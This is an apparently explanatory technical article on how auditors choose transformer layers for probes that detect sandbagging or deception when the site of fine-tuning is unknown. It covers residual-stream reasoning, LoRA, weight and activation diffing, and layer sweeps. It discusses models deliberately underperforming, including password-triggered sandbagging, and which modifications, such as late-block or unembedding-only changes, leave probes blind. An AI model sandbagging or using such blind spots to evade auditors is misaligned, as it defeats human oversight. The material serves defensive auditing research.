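# Choosing layers for probing a language model when it is not known where the model was modified

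## Probes, layers and what a change at one layer does to the rest

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations to predict something about the text the model is processing or the answer it will give. Typical targets are whether a statement is true, whether a prompt comes from a test, or whether the model is answering dishonestly. The model's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. A language model computes its answer in several dozen successive layers, each with its own activations, so the researcher also has to choose which layer's activations to use.

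Choosing a layer to probe is harder for an outside auditor than for the developer. The auditor receives the model's weights, and perhaps transcripts of its behaviour, but no account of its training. Someone may have fine-tuned the model (trained an existing model further on new data), and the auditor does not know whether this altered every layer or only a few. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute that deliberately imposed these conditions. The auditors had to find out which of five models were sandbagging, or performing below their true ability on an evaluation. They had the weights and a weaker reference model that they knew to be benign, but the rules forbade them to work out which original models the five came from. Without the original model, an auditor cannot subtract the old weights from the new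 ones to see what changed, and must choose where to probe without that information.

Part of the answer depends on measurement, but part follows from how the layers connect and holds for any standard transformer, however it was trained.

### The stack of blocks and the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". An embedding table turns each token into a vector, and a stack of blocks with the same structure then revises these vectors one block at a time. For example, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. After the last block, a linear map called the unembedding converts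 the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model then appends one token to the text and repeats the process.

Each block has two parts. Attention moves information from one position in the text to another, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP) then works on every position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each reads from the vector through a linear projection and adds its result back in. They call the running vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything that the blocks so far have added:

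h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l); W_l)

Here h(l) stands for the residual-stream vectors at all positions after l blocks, W_l for the weights of block l, and f for the joint contribution of attention and MLP. In a model with L blocks, numbered 0 to L−1, h(0) is the embeddings and h(L) is the final layer. A probe "at layer 40" reads h(40), the output of the first forty blocks. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang et al., 2026) splits the same update into two steps, attention and then MLP, with a normalisation before each, but this does not affect the argument below.

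How a change at one layer affects the rest of the model depends on which states attention can use. Attention at a given position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, as Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread*. In block l, it uses only the states h(l) at those positions, and nothing from higher layers. This remains true when inference software stores material from earlier positions in a key-value cache for reuse. Qasim and colleagues show that the cached entries for a layer are fixed projections of the residual stream at that layer and contain no further information. Influence therefore travels up the layers and forward through the text, and the top layers can affect the bottom ones only through the token that the model writes.

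### What fine-tuning changes

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, though not necessarily every layer equally. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as the old weights plus an increment that contains as many numbers as the model itself. A developer can also freeze some layers and train the rest, and one baseline in *LoRA* trained only the last two layers of GPT-2. An auditor can therefore suspect that only the last layers were altered without assuming an exotic attack, because training only those layers is an ordinary variant of fine-tuning that takes less compute.

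LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the most common economical method. It leaves a weight matrix W₀ frozen and learns a correction in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, with r (the rank) far smaller than d or k. At GPT-3's width of 12,288, a square W₀ holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 2 together hold 49,152. Hu and colleagues found that ranks as low as one or two could suffice. Training starts with B at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original.

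LoRA can be applied to any subset of the weight matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, and many later users copied them. The AI company Thinking Machines tested LoRA on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, and reports in *LoRA Without Regret* that results are better when the developer adapts all the matrices, especially the MLPs. LoRA then matched full fine-tuning on datasets of the size usual in post-training. The article compares kinds of matrix rather than depths, but a developer who follows its advice will modify every block.

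A developer using LoRA can add BA to W₀ and store only the sum, which makes the change harder for an auditor to locate. The merged file has the same shape as the original, and nothing in it marks which matrices changed. A separate adapter file lists the matrices it applies to, so the auditor can see where the model was modified.

### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes for image-recognition networks. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the features at each layer, kept its training from influencing the network, and compared the set of classifiers to thermometers placed at many points. For a property with two values, the usual form today is logistic regression:

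p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The vector h is a residual-stream state at the chosen layer, often at the last token of the prompt, or an average of the states over the tokens of an answer. The vector w has the same length and gives each coordinate a weight, b is an offset, and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. Training adjusts w and b to bring p close to 1 on the positive examples and close to 0 on the negative ones. The training problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio note, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. The probe can still overfit, because h may have thousands of coordinates and the auditor only a few hundred labelled examples. The usual precautions are to penalize large weights and test the probe on held-out data.

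A simpler variant skips the optimisation. The auditor sets w to the mean state of the positive examples minus the mean state of the negative examples. A new state h gets the score w·h, with b set so that zero falls halfway between the means. Laubrock uses such a direction to steer models. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) uses a similar method for its activation probes. It subtracts the states that random words produce from the state that a concept's name produces, then measures how closely later states align with the result.

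Researchers mostly compare probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two positive examples score 0.9 and 0.6, and two negative examples score 0.7 and 0.2. The positive example scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing b or the alarm threshold doesn't affect it.

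For the same reason, a value well below 0.5 means that the scores run in the wrong order, not that the threshold was badly set. Laubrock found this in a pilot in which commercial models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German chat message. The confidence ratings of GPT-5.4-mini gave values between 0.20 and 0.34. A researcher with labels can notice the reversed order and flip the sign, but an auditor who has no labelled examples of the suspected behaviour may not find out.

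A high score at a layer also has limited meaning. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, writes that it shows the property can be extracted from that layer and, citing earlier work, that high-dimensional states often make this too easy a standard. Alain and Bengio found that, in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, probes on layers with random weights brought the test error down from 8% to 2%, even though those layers had learned nothing about digits.

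### Below the first changed block nothing moves

Suppose an original model and a modified copy process the same tokens, and let m be the number of the first block whose weights differ between them. The embeddings h(0) are the same in both models if the developer didn't change the embedding table. If h(l) is the same in both and block l has the same weights, then h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l); W_l) is also the same. Repeating this step for every block below m shows that h(m) is the same. Block m applies different weights to this input, so h(m+1) is the first state that can differ. The difference then spreads through later blocks, including unmodified ones, because their input has changed.

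Every function of h(l) with l ≤ m, including any probe, therefore returns the same value for both models on the same tokens. More training data or a nonlinear probe would not help, because the activations at these layers do not differ between the models. If the auditor trains the probe on a fixed set of labelled texts, the original and the modified model also yield the same w and b, apart from rounding, which can vary with hardware and batch size.

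If a developer fine-tunes only the last four blocks of an 80-block model, numbers 76 to 79, the states up to and including h(76) remain the same as in the original model. A probe at layer 40 therefore gives exactly the same score as before for any prompt. A probe at the final layer uses h(80), which depends on all four altered blocks, so the change can affect its score, though the probe may not detect the change well.

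A change at one layer may affect later layers only on some prompts. A LoRA correction BA contributes nothing to an input x for which Ax is zero, and a developer may have trained the model to behave normally unless some condition holds. On many prompts, the states above the modified layer may therefore be close to the original ones, so a probe placed there still needs prompts that trigger the changed behaviour.

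Experimenters who know where a model was modified routinely probe only later layers. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) injected one of nine sentences into a model's internal states at a chosen layer, then trained a nine-way logistic regression probe to identify the sentence, using only layers after the injection. In the main setting, with the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the injection was at layer 0 and the probe at layer 24. An auditor would like to do the same but doesn't know which layer was modified.

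The embedding table and the unembedding lie outside the stack of blocks. A change to the embedding table alters h(0), so it can affect a probe at any layer. A change to the unembedding alone acts after h(L), so it can alter every answer the model gives without changing any residual-stream state on a given text. A probe reading those states can't detect the change, even at the final layer.

### When a probe before the site responds anyway

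The rule compares two models on the same tokens, but the tokens can differ when each model generates its own text. Suppose the 80-block model above has learned to give wrong answers in chemistry tests. At the last token of the question, its lower 76 blocks compute the same thing as before, but the top four change the answer from the correct option C to the wrong option B. The model writes "B", which becomes the next input to the lowest block, so from that position onwards the lower blocks also process different text.

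The state at a position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it, so the states for two texts cannot diverge before the first token that differs. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) relies on this when it treats the states before the user's prompt as identical across all user prompts for a given model. The states are practically certain to diverge at the first differing token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different tokens after the same text almost surely produce different states.

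A deception probe at layer 40, below the site of the modification, may still react to the modified model's answers, but only through their text. If someone fed the same transcript to the original model, the score at layer 40 would be identical at every token. An honest mistake and a deliberate one can consist of the same words, and a probe below the site then gives them the same score. The score can still be useful, particularly if the model writes out its reasoning and so puts much more of what it is doing into the text. But the probe is then working as a classifier of transcripts, and another model reading the transcript could in principle do the same job. The cleanest position for testing the model itself is the last token of the prompt, because the model has not yet written anything.

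A probe below the site can also detect the condition that the changed behaviour depends on. If a model underperforms unless a password appears in the prompt, a probe at layer 40 may detect the password with an AUROC near 1.0, because the password is part of the input. The probe would work equally well on the original model, whose behaviour does not depend on the password. The same applies to less artificial conditions. Laubrock cites work by Heidari and colleagues, who studied one model's published training checkpoints and found that the base model already represented whether it was under evaluation, and that supervised fine-tuning amplified this representation. An auditor who finds such a representation knows that the model could act on it, but whether the model does so depends on weights in higher layers.

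Laubrock's experiments with true and false statements, some of them negated, show that a model can represent information without using it. Probes recovered the truth of the statements at or near ceiling in every model tested, but several base models failed to use it in their answers. Post-training repaired those answers. A truth probe would have scored much the same on a model that answered badly and on its repaired successor. Auditors therefore have reason to ask exactly what a probe's labels distinguish, because labels that mark a property of the prompt produce a probe for that property at any layer.

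### Why the last layer is not simply the best

Given the rule, the final layer looks like the safe choice, since every block lies below it. But later layers do not contain more information, at least in the strict sense, even though more computation has gone into them.

Qasim and colleagues prove that the residual-stream states of all positions at any one layer fully determine the model's output. They also checked the claim on six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters by transplanting residual states between runs on different tasks; at every layer, the patched output distribution matched the original one exactly. These are small models, but the property follows from the architecture and does not depend on size. If X is the input, then X determines h(l), and h(l) alone determines h(l+1). For any such chain the data processing inequality applies, which Alain and Bengio already used to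 think about probes:

I(X; h(l+1)) ≤ I(X; h(l))

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. No layer can hold more information about the input than the layer before it, and in practice it holds hardly any less. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that under standard training, two different prompts almost surely produce different final states at the last token. They also found no two prompts with the same state in billions of comparisons across six language models. Deliberate choices such as quantisation, which rounds numbers coarsely, can break this guarantee.

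The inequality applies to all positions together, but most probes read only one. The information at a single position can grow with depth, because attention brings it in from other positions. At layer 0, the last token's state holds that token's embedding and nothing about the rest of the prompt. According to Laubrock, when a prompt presents a text and then asks about it, information usually passes from the text to the last position either through the positions of the question or directly. A probe on the last token therefore has to read from a late enough layer for the relevant information to have arrived.

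The inequality also applies to one fixed model, while the auditor's problem involves two. Let a coin toss M decide whether the original or the modified model runs on a given text. Up to layer m, the states contain no information about M. That information can enter only at the changed blocks. The blocks after the last changed one are the same in both models, so they can preserve or lose information about M but cannot add any. Judged by information alone, the best layer for detecting a modification is therefore the one directly after the last changed block.

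How easily a linear probe can read the information varies a great deal with depth. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a printout of its raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the picture helps someone who must decide whether to run. In language models, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues recovers the exact prompt from the states at a given layer, so the whole text is still there. But the algorithm has to try candidate tokens one position at a time until the resulting state matches, which is a much more powerful method than a linear probe's weighted sum of coordinates.

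In image networks, linear readability rose almost continuously with depth. On ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, probe error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last residual block. Alain and Bengio explain that training directly rewards a final layer from which a linear classifier can read the class, and that the classes become separable in earlier layers as a by-product. Their probes predicted the same classes that the network had learned to predict.

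Training a language model rewards a final layer from which a linear map can read the next token, but an auditor may be probing for a property that is not a token, such as whether an answer is deliberately wrong. The last layers may show such a property clearly if it directly affects the next token, but otherwise training does not reward keeping it in a form that is easy to probe. The residual stream also has limited room. Elhage and colleagues estimate that, by the middle of a 50-layer transformer, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the residual stream as it has dimensions. What one block writes stays there unless another removes it, and they report hints that some neurons and attention heads do so by reading a component and writing its negative.

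Readability can thus fall as well as rise with depth in a language model, so we can't assume it follows the rising curve seen in the image networks. In the experiments on encoded reasoning mentioned above, the margin by which concept probes picked out the right passages peaked around layer 20 and then declined slowly. Those experiments covered one model and one kind of probe, so we can't infer much from them about how large the decline is for deception or sandbagging.

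### Coverage against readability

We can define a probe's coverage as the set of blocks whose modification could alter its reading on a given text. For a probe at layer l, these are blocks 0 to l−1, so coverage grows with each higher layer. For the 80-block model, the number of changed blocks below the probe is as follows.

| Blocks the developer changed | Layer 40 | Layer 60 | Layer 77 | Final layer (80) |
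|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (0–79) | 40 of 80 | 60 of 80 | 77 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| 30–39 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 50–59 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 76–79 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

If the developer trained all blocks, a probe at layer 40 has forty changed blocks below it, though these may not include the ones that matter for the behaviour. If the developer changed only a band in the lower half, probing above layer 40 covers no more of the changed blocks and may make the activations harder to read. An auditor should worry about cases with no changed blocks below the probe, because a mid-depth probe then fails completely and without any sign of failure. It can still score well on held-out test data, since that data tests a property that the unmodified layers represent well.

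A rough calculation can weigh these two considerations. Let c(l) be the auditor's probability that the relevant change lies below layer l, and r(l) the probability that a probe at layer l detects the behaviour if the change does lie below it. Ignoring false alarms and anything the probe picks up from the text of the answers, the chance of detection is c(l) × r(l). At the final layer, c is 1 or very close to it. Suppose the auditor gives a 10% probability to a change confined to the last four blocks and otherwise expects it below layer 40. Then c(40) is 0.9, and a probe at layer 40 is the better single choice if its r is more than about 11% higher, in relative terms, than the final-layer probe's. If r is 0.6 at the final layer, it would have to be above about 0.67 at layer 40.

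If the probability of a late change rises to 50%, the mid-depth probe needs twice the final-layer probe's detection rate to match it overall. When the final-layer rate is 0.6, the mid-depth probe would need a rate of 1.2, which is impossible. The case for the final layer therefore depends on how seriously the auditor takes the possibility of a late and narrow modification, and a moderate loss of readability at that layer does not refute it. Such a modification is possible, but there is no special reason to assume it by default, since in Laubrock's two models with published checkpoints, the weights responsible for one effect of post-training were in the early layers.

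## Finding where a model was modified

An auditor who can find out which blocks a developer changed doesn't need to estimate the probability that the change lies below a given layer. How precisely the auditor can locate the change depends mainly on access to the original model. With the original's weights, the auditor can identify the changed blocks exactly. Its activations alone give only a partial answer, and without either, the auditor has to rely on much weaker comparisons.

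### Comparing weights

With the weights of both models, the auditor doesn't need to run either of them. For each block, the auditor subtracts the old weights from the new ones and divides the size of the difference by the size of the old weights:

d(l) = ‖W′_l − W_l‖ / ‖W_l‖

Here W_l and W′_l are the weights of block l in the original and modified models, and the bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. d(l) is exactly zero for any block the developer did not change. If the developer of an 80-block model trained only blocks 76 to 79, d(l) is zero for the first 76 blocks and positive for the last four. The embedding table and the unembedding need the same comparison.

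*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure to study ordinary fine-tuning. It takes the Frobenius norm of the change in a block's four attention matrices, without dividing by the size of the original weights. This measure would be zero if a developer had trained only the MLPs, so an auditor needs to include every matrix.

The differences in individual matrices also show whether the developer used LoRA or full fine-tuning. Merging a LoRA of rank r changes a matrix by the product BA, which has rank r or less, while full fine-tuning usually leaves a difference of much higher rank. A singular value decomposition splits the difference into independent components, and the number of nonzero components is its rank.

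A positive difference is weaker evidence than a zero. Rounding to the 16-bit format bfloat16 can shift a weight by up to about 0.4%, so two files with different storage histories may differ slightly in every block. The auditor then has to look for blocks that differ more than the rest. A developer could also reorder the neurons inside an MLP, along with the matching rows and columns of its matrices, which would make d(l) large without changing the function the block computes.

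### Comparing activations

Sometimes an auditor can obtain only activations, for example because the developer runs both models and returns their internal states. Both models then have to process the same tokens. At each layer the auditor computes the relative difference between the two states and averages it over many tokens:

e(l) = ‖h′(l) − h(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

Layers before the modification are unchanged, so e(l) is zero up to the input of the first changed block and usually positive after it. If e(l) is first positive at h(77), the first changed block is number 76.

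Small rounding differences can appear here too, and they tend to grow with depth. The auditor can measure them by running the original model twice with different batch sizes and treating the difference between the runs as the noise level. The choice of texts also matters, because a block trained to respond to a password might show no difference on ordinary web pages.

This test finds only the first changed block, because the difference then carries through every later block, changed or not. An auditor who can also insert states into the models can test each block separately, by giving block l the same input in both models and comparing the outputs. If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, block l itself has changed. Repeating this for each block produces a list of changed blocks, but it may miss blocks that differ only on inputs the auditor didn't try.

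Researchers often summarise the comparison with centred kernel alignment (CKA). It compares two sets of states through the similarities between texts instead of coordinate by coordinate. Suppose both models process N texts, and the auditor averages each model's states at layer l to get one vector per text. The auditor subtracts the mean vector from all of them and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix, H for the original model and H′ for the modified one. The product K = HHᵀ is then an N-by-N table with the inner product of every pair of texts, and K′ is the same table for the modified model. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables:

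CKA = tr(KK′) / √(tr(K²) · tr(K′²))

The numerator multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the texts are related to one another in the same way in both models, up to an overall scale.

Rotating all the states, rescaling them or adding the same vector to each does not change CKA. Its insensitivity to rotation is useful because some compression tools rotate the coordinates of the whole residual stream and adjust the weights to compensate. This leaves the model's outputs unchanged and CKA at 1, but makes e(l) large at every layer.

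CKA ignores constant shifts, which is a disadvantage because such a shift can alter a model's behaviour considerably. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that Zhao and colleagues studied, fine-tuning lowered CKA only to about 0.94 at the final layer, but the distance between the mean states rose from below 1 in most layers to over 12 at the end. This makes e(l) the better measure for finding the first changed block.

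### Reading the difference with the Activation Difference Lens

The difference between the two models' activations can also show what the developer trained the model on. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called the Activation Difference Lens. It requires no knowledge of the fine-tuning data and uses text unrelated to it.

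The researcher runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and records each model's residual-stream states at the middle layer for the first five tokens. Subtracting the original model's states from the fine-tuned model's and averaging over all samples gives one difference vector for each of the five positions. Averaging largely removes differences that depend on the individual text, so each vector contains what fine-tuning adds regardless of the input.

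Two techniques then translate each vector into words. The logit lens applies the model's last normalisation and the unembedding to the vector, as if it were a final state, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats unrelated words in pairs, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a placeholder. The researcher replaces the state at the placeholder with a scaled copy of the difference vector, and the model's next-token prediction tends to be a word for whatever the vector represents. Patchscope gave the clearer results. For a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

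In the last step, called steering, the researcher adds a scaled difference vector to the fine-tuned model's states at every position while the model answers 20 everyday prompts. A grading model helps find the largest scale at which the text remains coherent. The answers become more like the fine-tuning data. When Minder and colleagues asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking produced text resembling a cake manual.

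The study tested 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. They were built from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Training had implanted a false fact in 20 of them. Six had been trained on harmful advice, which led to wider misbehaviour, and another six played a game in which they had to hide a word. The last was the cat-loving model.

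An agent based on GPT-5 received the word lists and steered answers, could send the models up to five prompts, and then had to describe the fine-tuning objective. It identified the broad objective in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation results did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both agents were less successful at identifying the details. The first received one of the top two grades on a five-grade scale for 30% of the organisms, and the second for 1%.

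Minder and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected it to have the richest representations. They also compared layers at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% depth, using two small models and three false facts. The word lists became more relevant with depth, up to the last layer, while steering worked best in the middle. They kept the middle layer as a compromise and suggest that 75% depth might do even better. The best layer depended on how they used the vector, even for the same model and modification.

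If the developer changed only blocks in the upper half of the model, the difference at the middle layer is zero, and an auditor who applies the lens only at that layer finds nothing. An auditor should therefore first compute e(l) at all layers and then apply the lens above the first changed block.

Minder and colleagues also warn that their success may not carry over to broader fine-tuning. They think the trace is a form of overfitting, in which the model can reduce its training error by constantly representing the topic that all the training samples share. When they removed the difference direction from the model's states, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, better on ordinary text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace considerably, and at equal proportions no agent averaged above grade 2. It also weakened the implanted fact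 in some models. In the organisms trained on harmful advice, however, the misbehaviour persisted after mixing even though the trace shrank.

Comparisons of base models with their chat versions showed little or no readable trace. A clear result from the lens is therefore good evidence of narrow training, but an empty result does not show that a model is unmodified. None of the 33 organisms was trained to sandbag, so the 91% figure does not cover that case.

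### Without the original model

The weight comparison and the activation comparison both require the original model, which the auditors in the AI Security Institute's exercise did not have. The usefulness of a substitute depends on how closely it is related to the model under audit.

The most useful substitute for the original is an earlier version of the same model. A chat model usually descends from a published base model, and the auditor can subtract the base model's weights or activations. The difference then includes the effects of ordinary chat training as well as any suspicious addition. Chat training often changes every block, so finding the first changed block does little to locate the addition. The auditor may still be able to read the addition's content from the difference. Minder and colleagues used the base model as the reference for five false-fact organisms on each of two models,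 and their agent did about as well as with the correct original. The trace was weaker but still outweighed the effects of chat training. That result depends on the same narrow training data, so it probably would not hold for a modification trained on varied material.

Two models fine-tuned from a common ancestor can also be compared, but a difference between them may come from either one's training. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares four versions of a robot-control model fine-tuned on different tasks. The cosine similarity between their mean activations was 0.998 to 0.999 in the middle of the network and 0.973 to 0.992 at the last layer. These similarities show where the versions diverge, but not which version, if any, has an unwanted behaviour.

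Subtracting the states of an unrelated reference model is meaningless, because they may have a different length, and even if they don't, the same coordinate has no common meaning in two separately trained models. CKA can still be computed, because the tables of pairwise similarities have the same size for any model. But separately trained models differ at every layer for reasons unrelated to the modification, and the auditor has no baseline for how large those differences should be. Minder and colleagues did not test this case. A weaker benign model can still show how an honest model answers the same questions, which may help the auditor interpret a probe's scores but does not locate a change.

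One could also compare layers within the suspect model, which requires no reference model. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) measures the similarity (CKA) between each layer and its neighbours and looks for layers where it drops. In one model, the representation shifted noticeably between the 8th and 14th layers and changed little after the 15th. These shifts were present before fine-tuning and hardly depended on the test data. They reflect how the model processes text in general, so they are not signs of tampering.

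### Where fine-tuning changes a model most

If the auditor can't locate the change, general findings about fine-tuning might suggest where to expect it. Studies from 2020 and 2021 found that fine-tuning BERT, a language model from 2018, mostly affected its top layers. Newer and larger models show a similar pattern.

Zhao and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, the CKA similarity between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then dropped. They also did their own fine-tuning and measured how much the weights changed. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the change in the attention matrices was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint and exceeded 0.10 in the last layers. They suggest that the training signal is strongest near the output and weakens toward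 the earlier layers.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also reports the largest changes in late layers, for Arabic, German and Chinese. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for its four models, where the largest change in CKA came between about 90% depth and the final layer.

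The architecture explains part of this pattern. Each changed block receives the differences from earlier blocks and adds its own to the residual stream, so activations can diverge increasingly with depth even if training changed all blocks equally. Weight measurements don't accumulate differences this way, but they also show larger changes near the top, at least for attention.

However, fine-tuning can also change the lower layers. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the early layers changed about half as much as the last one, so a probe at mid-depth would have had many changed blocks below it. These measurements come from ordinary training that was free to change the whole model, so an auditor cannot use them to estimate how likely it is that someone deliberately restricted training to the last few layers.

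### Why the most changed layer may not matter most

Li and colleagues asked whether the layers that change most during fine-tuning are also the ones the fine-tuned model relies on. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two datasets for each task. They then used edge attribution patching to look for the components that each fine-tuned model relied on.

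The method treats the model as a network of components, mainly attention heads and MLPs. An edge connects the output of one component, u, to the input of a later one, v. Each test input x has a corrupted version x′ that lacks the crucial information. For example, the corrupted version of the film review "a sometimes tedious film" has a mask in place of "tedious". Performance, written L, is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer.

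The direct way to measure an edge's importance would be to replace what it carries with what it carries on the corrupted input, and see how far L falls. Doing this separately for every edge is expensive, so edge attribution patching estimates the effect from a gradient:

S(u→v) = | E[ ∇L · Δa ] |

Here Δa is the change in v's input caused by corrupting u's output, and ∇L measures how strongly L responds to small changes in that input. Their product approximates the effect of the replacement, E averages it over the test examples, and the bars denote the absolute value. The approximation is accurate only if L responds roughly linearly.

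Li and colleagues therefore checked it with actual replacements. Corrupting the 400 highest-scoring edges reduced performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The high-scoring edges clearly matter more than average, but corrupting random edges also did a lot of damage, so the scores don't cleanly separate the parts doing the task from the rest.

When Li and colleagues added up the scores by layer, importance was concentrated in a few layers, and many contributed almost nothing. The important layers were not necessarily those whose attention patterns or representations had changed most. Li and colleagues describe the relationship between importance and change as weak, and the two distributions as largely uncorrelated. They base this on comparing the profiles across layers and give no correlation coefficient for it.

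The result has limits for an auditor. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and all three tasks were ordinary ones with known correct answers. Edge attribution finds whatever components the model needs for the task, including those that formed during pretraining and changed little during fine-tuning, so some mismatch with the most changed layers is expected. An auditor looking for sandbagging needs to find the components that lower the model's performance, and these experiments don't show whether those components would be near the largest changes.

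*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) also found that weight changes grow towards the upper layers. However, the size of the change at about 60% depth best tracked how much a model's accuracy changed.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by dividing the layers into five segments and training LoRA corrections in selected segments, keeping the number of trainable parameters roughly the same. With the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, training one of the inner segments gave 37.5% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28% for LoRA in all layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the top segment gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. These results show where training helps most, which may differ from where ordinary fine-tuning stores a new ability.

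The robot-control model is a counterexample. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* compares a version that outputs movements as discrete tokens with one fine-tuned to output continuous values. In this comparison, fine-tuning reshaped the final third of the layers and left the earlier ones intact, and the programs tied to spatial coordinates were in the layers that changed most. The change in output format also affected the late layers more than the choice of training tasks did. A large change near the output can therefore matter to the behaviour, but it can also reflect little more than a new answer format.

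*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that causal tracing results did not predict which layer's MLP was best to edit when replacing a fact. Causal tracing adds noise to a model's representation of a subject, then restores the clean state at one layer at a time. Researchers had taken recovery of the correct fact as a sign that it was stored around the restored layer. The finding applies to probing only by analogy, because editing and probing are different operations.

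An auditor who has located a modification can rule out every layer before the first changed block. Among the remaining layers, the size of the change is a poor guide to where a probe will work best. A linear probe needs a layer where states with the behaviour are easy to separate from states without it, and a large change does not guarantee this. For example, if fine-tuning adds the same large vector to every state at a layer, the two models differ greatly there, but sandbagged and honest answers are no easier to tell apart than before. The auditor has to measure the separation directly by training probes at several depths.

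## How probe accuracy varies from the middle to the final layer

Auditors usually compare depths with a layer sweep, in which they train a separate probe at every layer, or every few layers, on the same labelled examples and compare the scores on held-out data. The results of published sweeps differ widely. In some, scores peak between 50% and 70% of the model's depth. In others, they are flat from the first third of the model to the end, and in one they peak at the second of 32 layers.

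### Running a layer sweep

The auditor starts with labelled transcripts, such as honest answers and lies, runs each one through the model, and stores the residual-stream states at every layer. This takes little compute because the text already exists, so the model can process each transcript in one pass without generating anything. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), replaying about 21,000 short transcripts through four models of 24 to 72 billion parameters took 2.4 GPU-hours.

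Using the wrong chat markers or number format can corrupt the stored states. Chat models use special markers around each turn, and the wrong markers change every state after them. Goyal and colleagues therefore checked that each model gave its stored replies a higher probability with its own markers than with wrong ones. The states of Gemma 3 27B also exceed the range of float16, a common 16-bit number format, so they can't be stored correctly in it.

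The auditor then needs one vector for each transcript at each layer, taken from a single token or averaged over the answer. This choice has to be the same at every layer, or the sweep will mix the effect of token position with the effect of depth.

Next, the auditor standardises each coordinate j of the vector:

z_j = (h_j − μ_j) / s_j

The auditor computes the mean μ_j and standard deviation s_j from the training examples only, and applies the same values to the test examples. Without standardising the coordinates this way, the penalty on large weights would favour coordinates with large values. It would also affect each layer differently, because residual-stream vectors tend to get longer with depth.

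At each layer the auditor fits a logistic regression that minimises the average log loss plus a penalty:

J(w, b) = −(1/N) Σ [y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

Here N is the number of training examples, y is the label (1 or 0), p is the probe's output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best λ can differ between layers, so the auditor chooses it separately for each layer by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training the probe on part of the training data and testing it on the rest.

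Related examples should stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. The dataset that Goyal and colleagues used has 6 to 12 transcripts for each factual statement. With a random split, nearly every statement in the test data would also appear in the training data, so a probe could score well by recognising the statements. Goyal and colleagues assigned all transcripts of a statement to the same side, and did the same within cross-validation.

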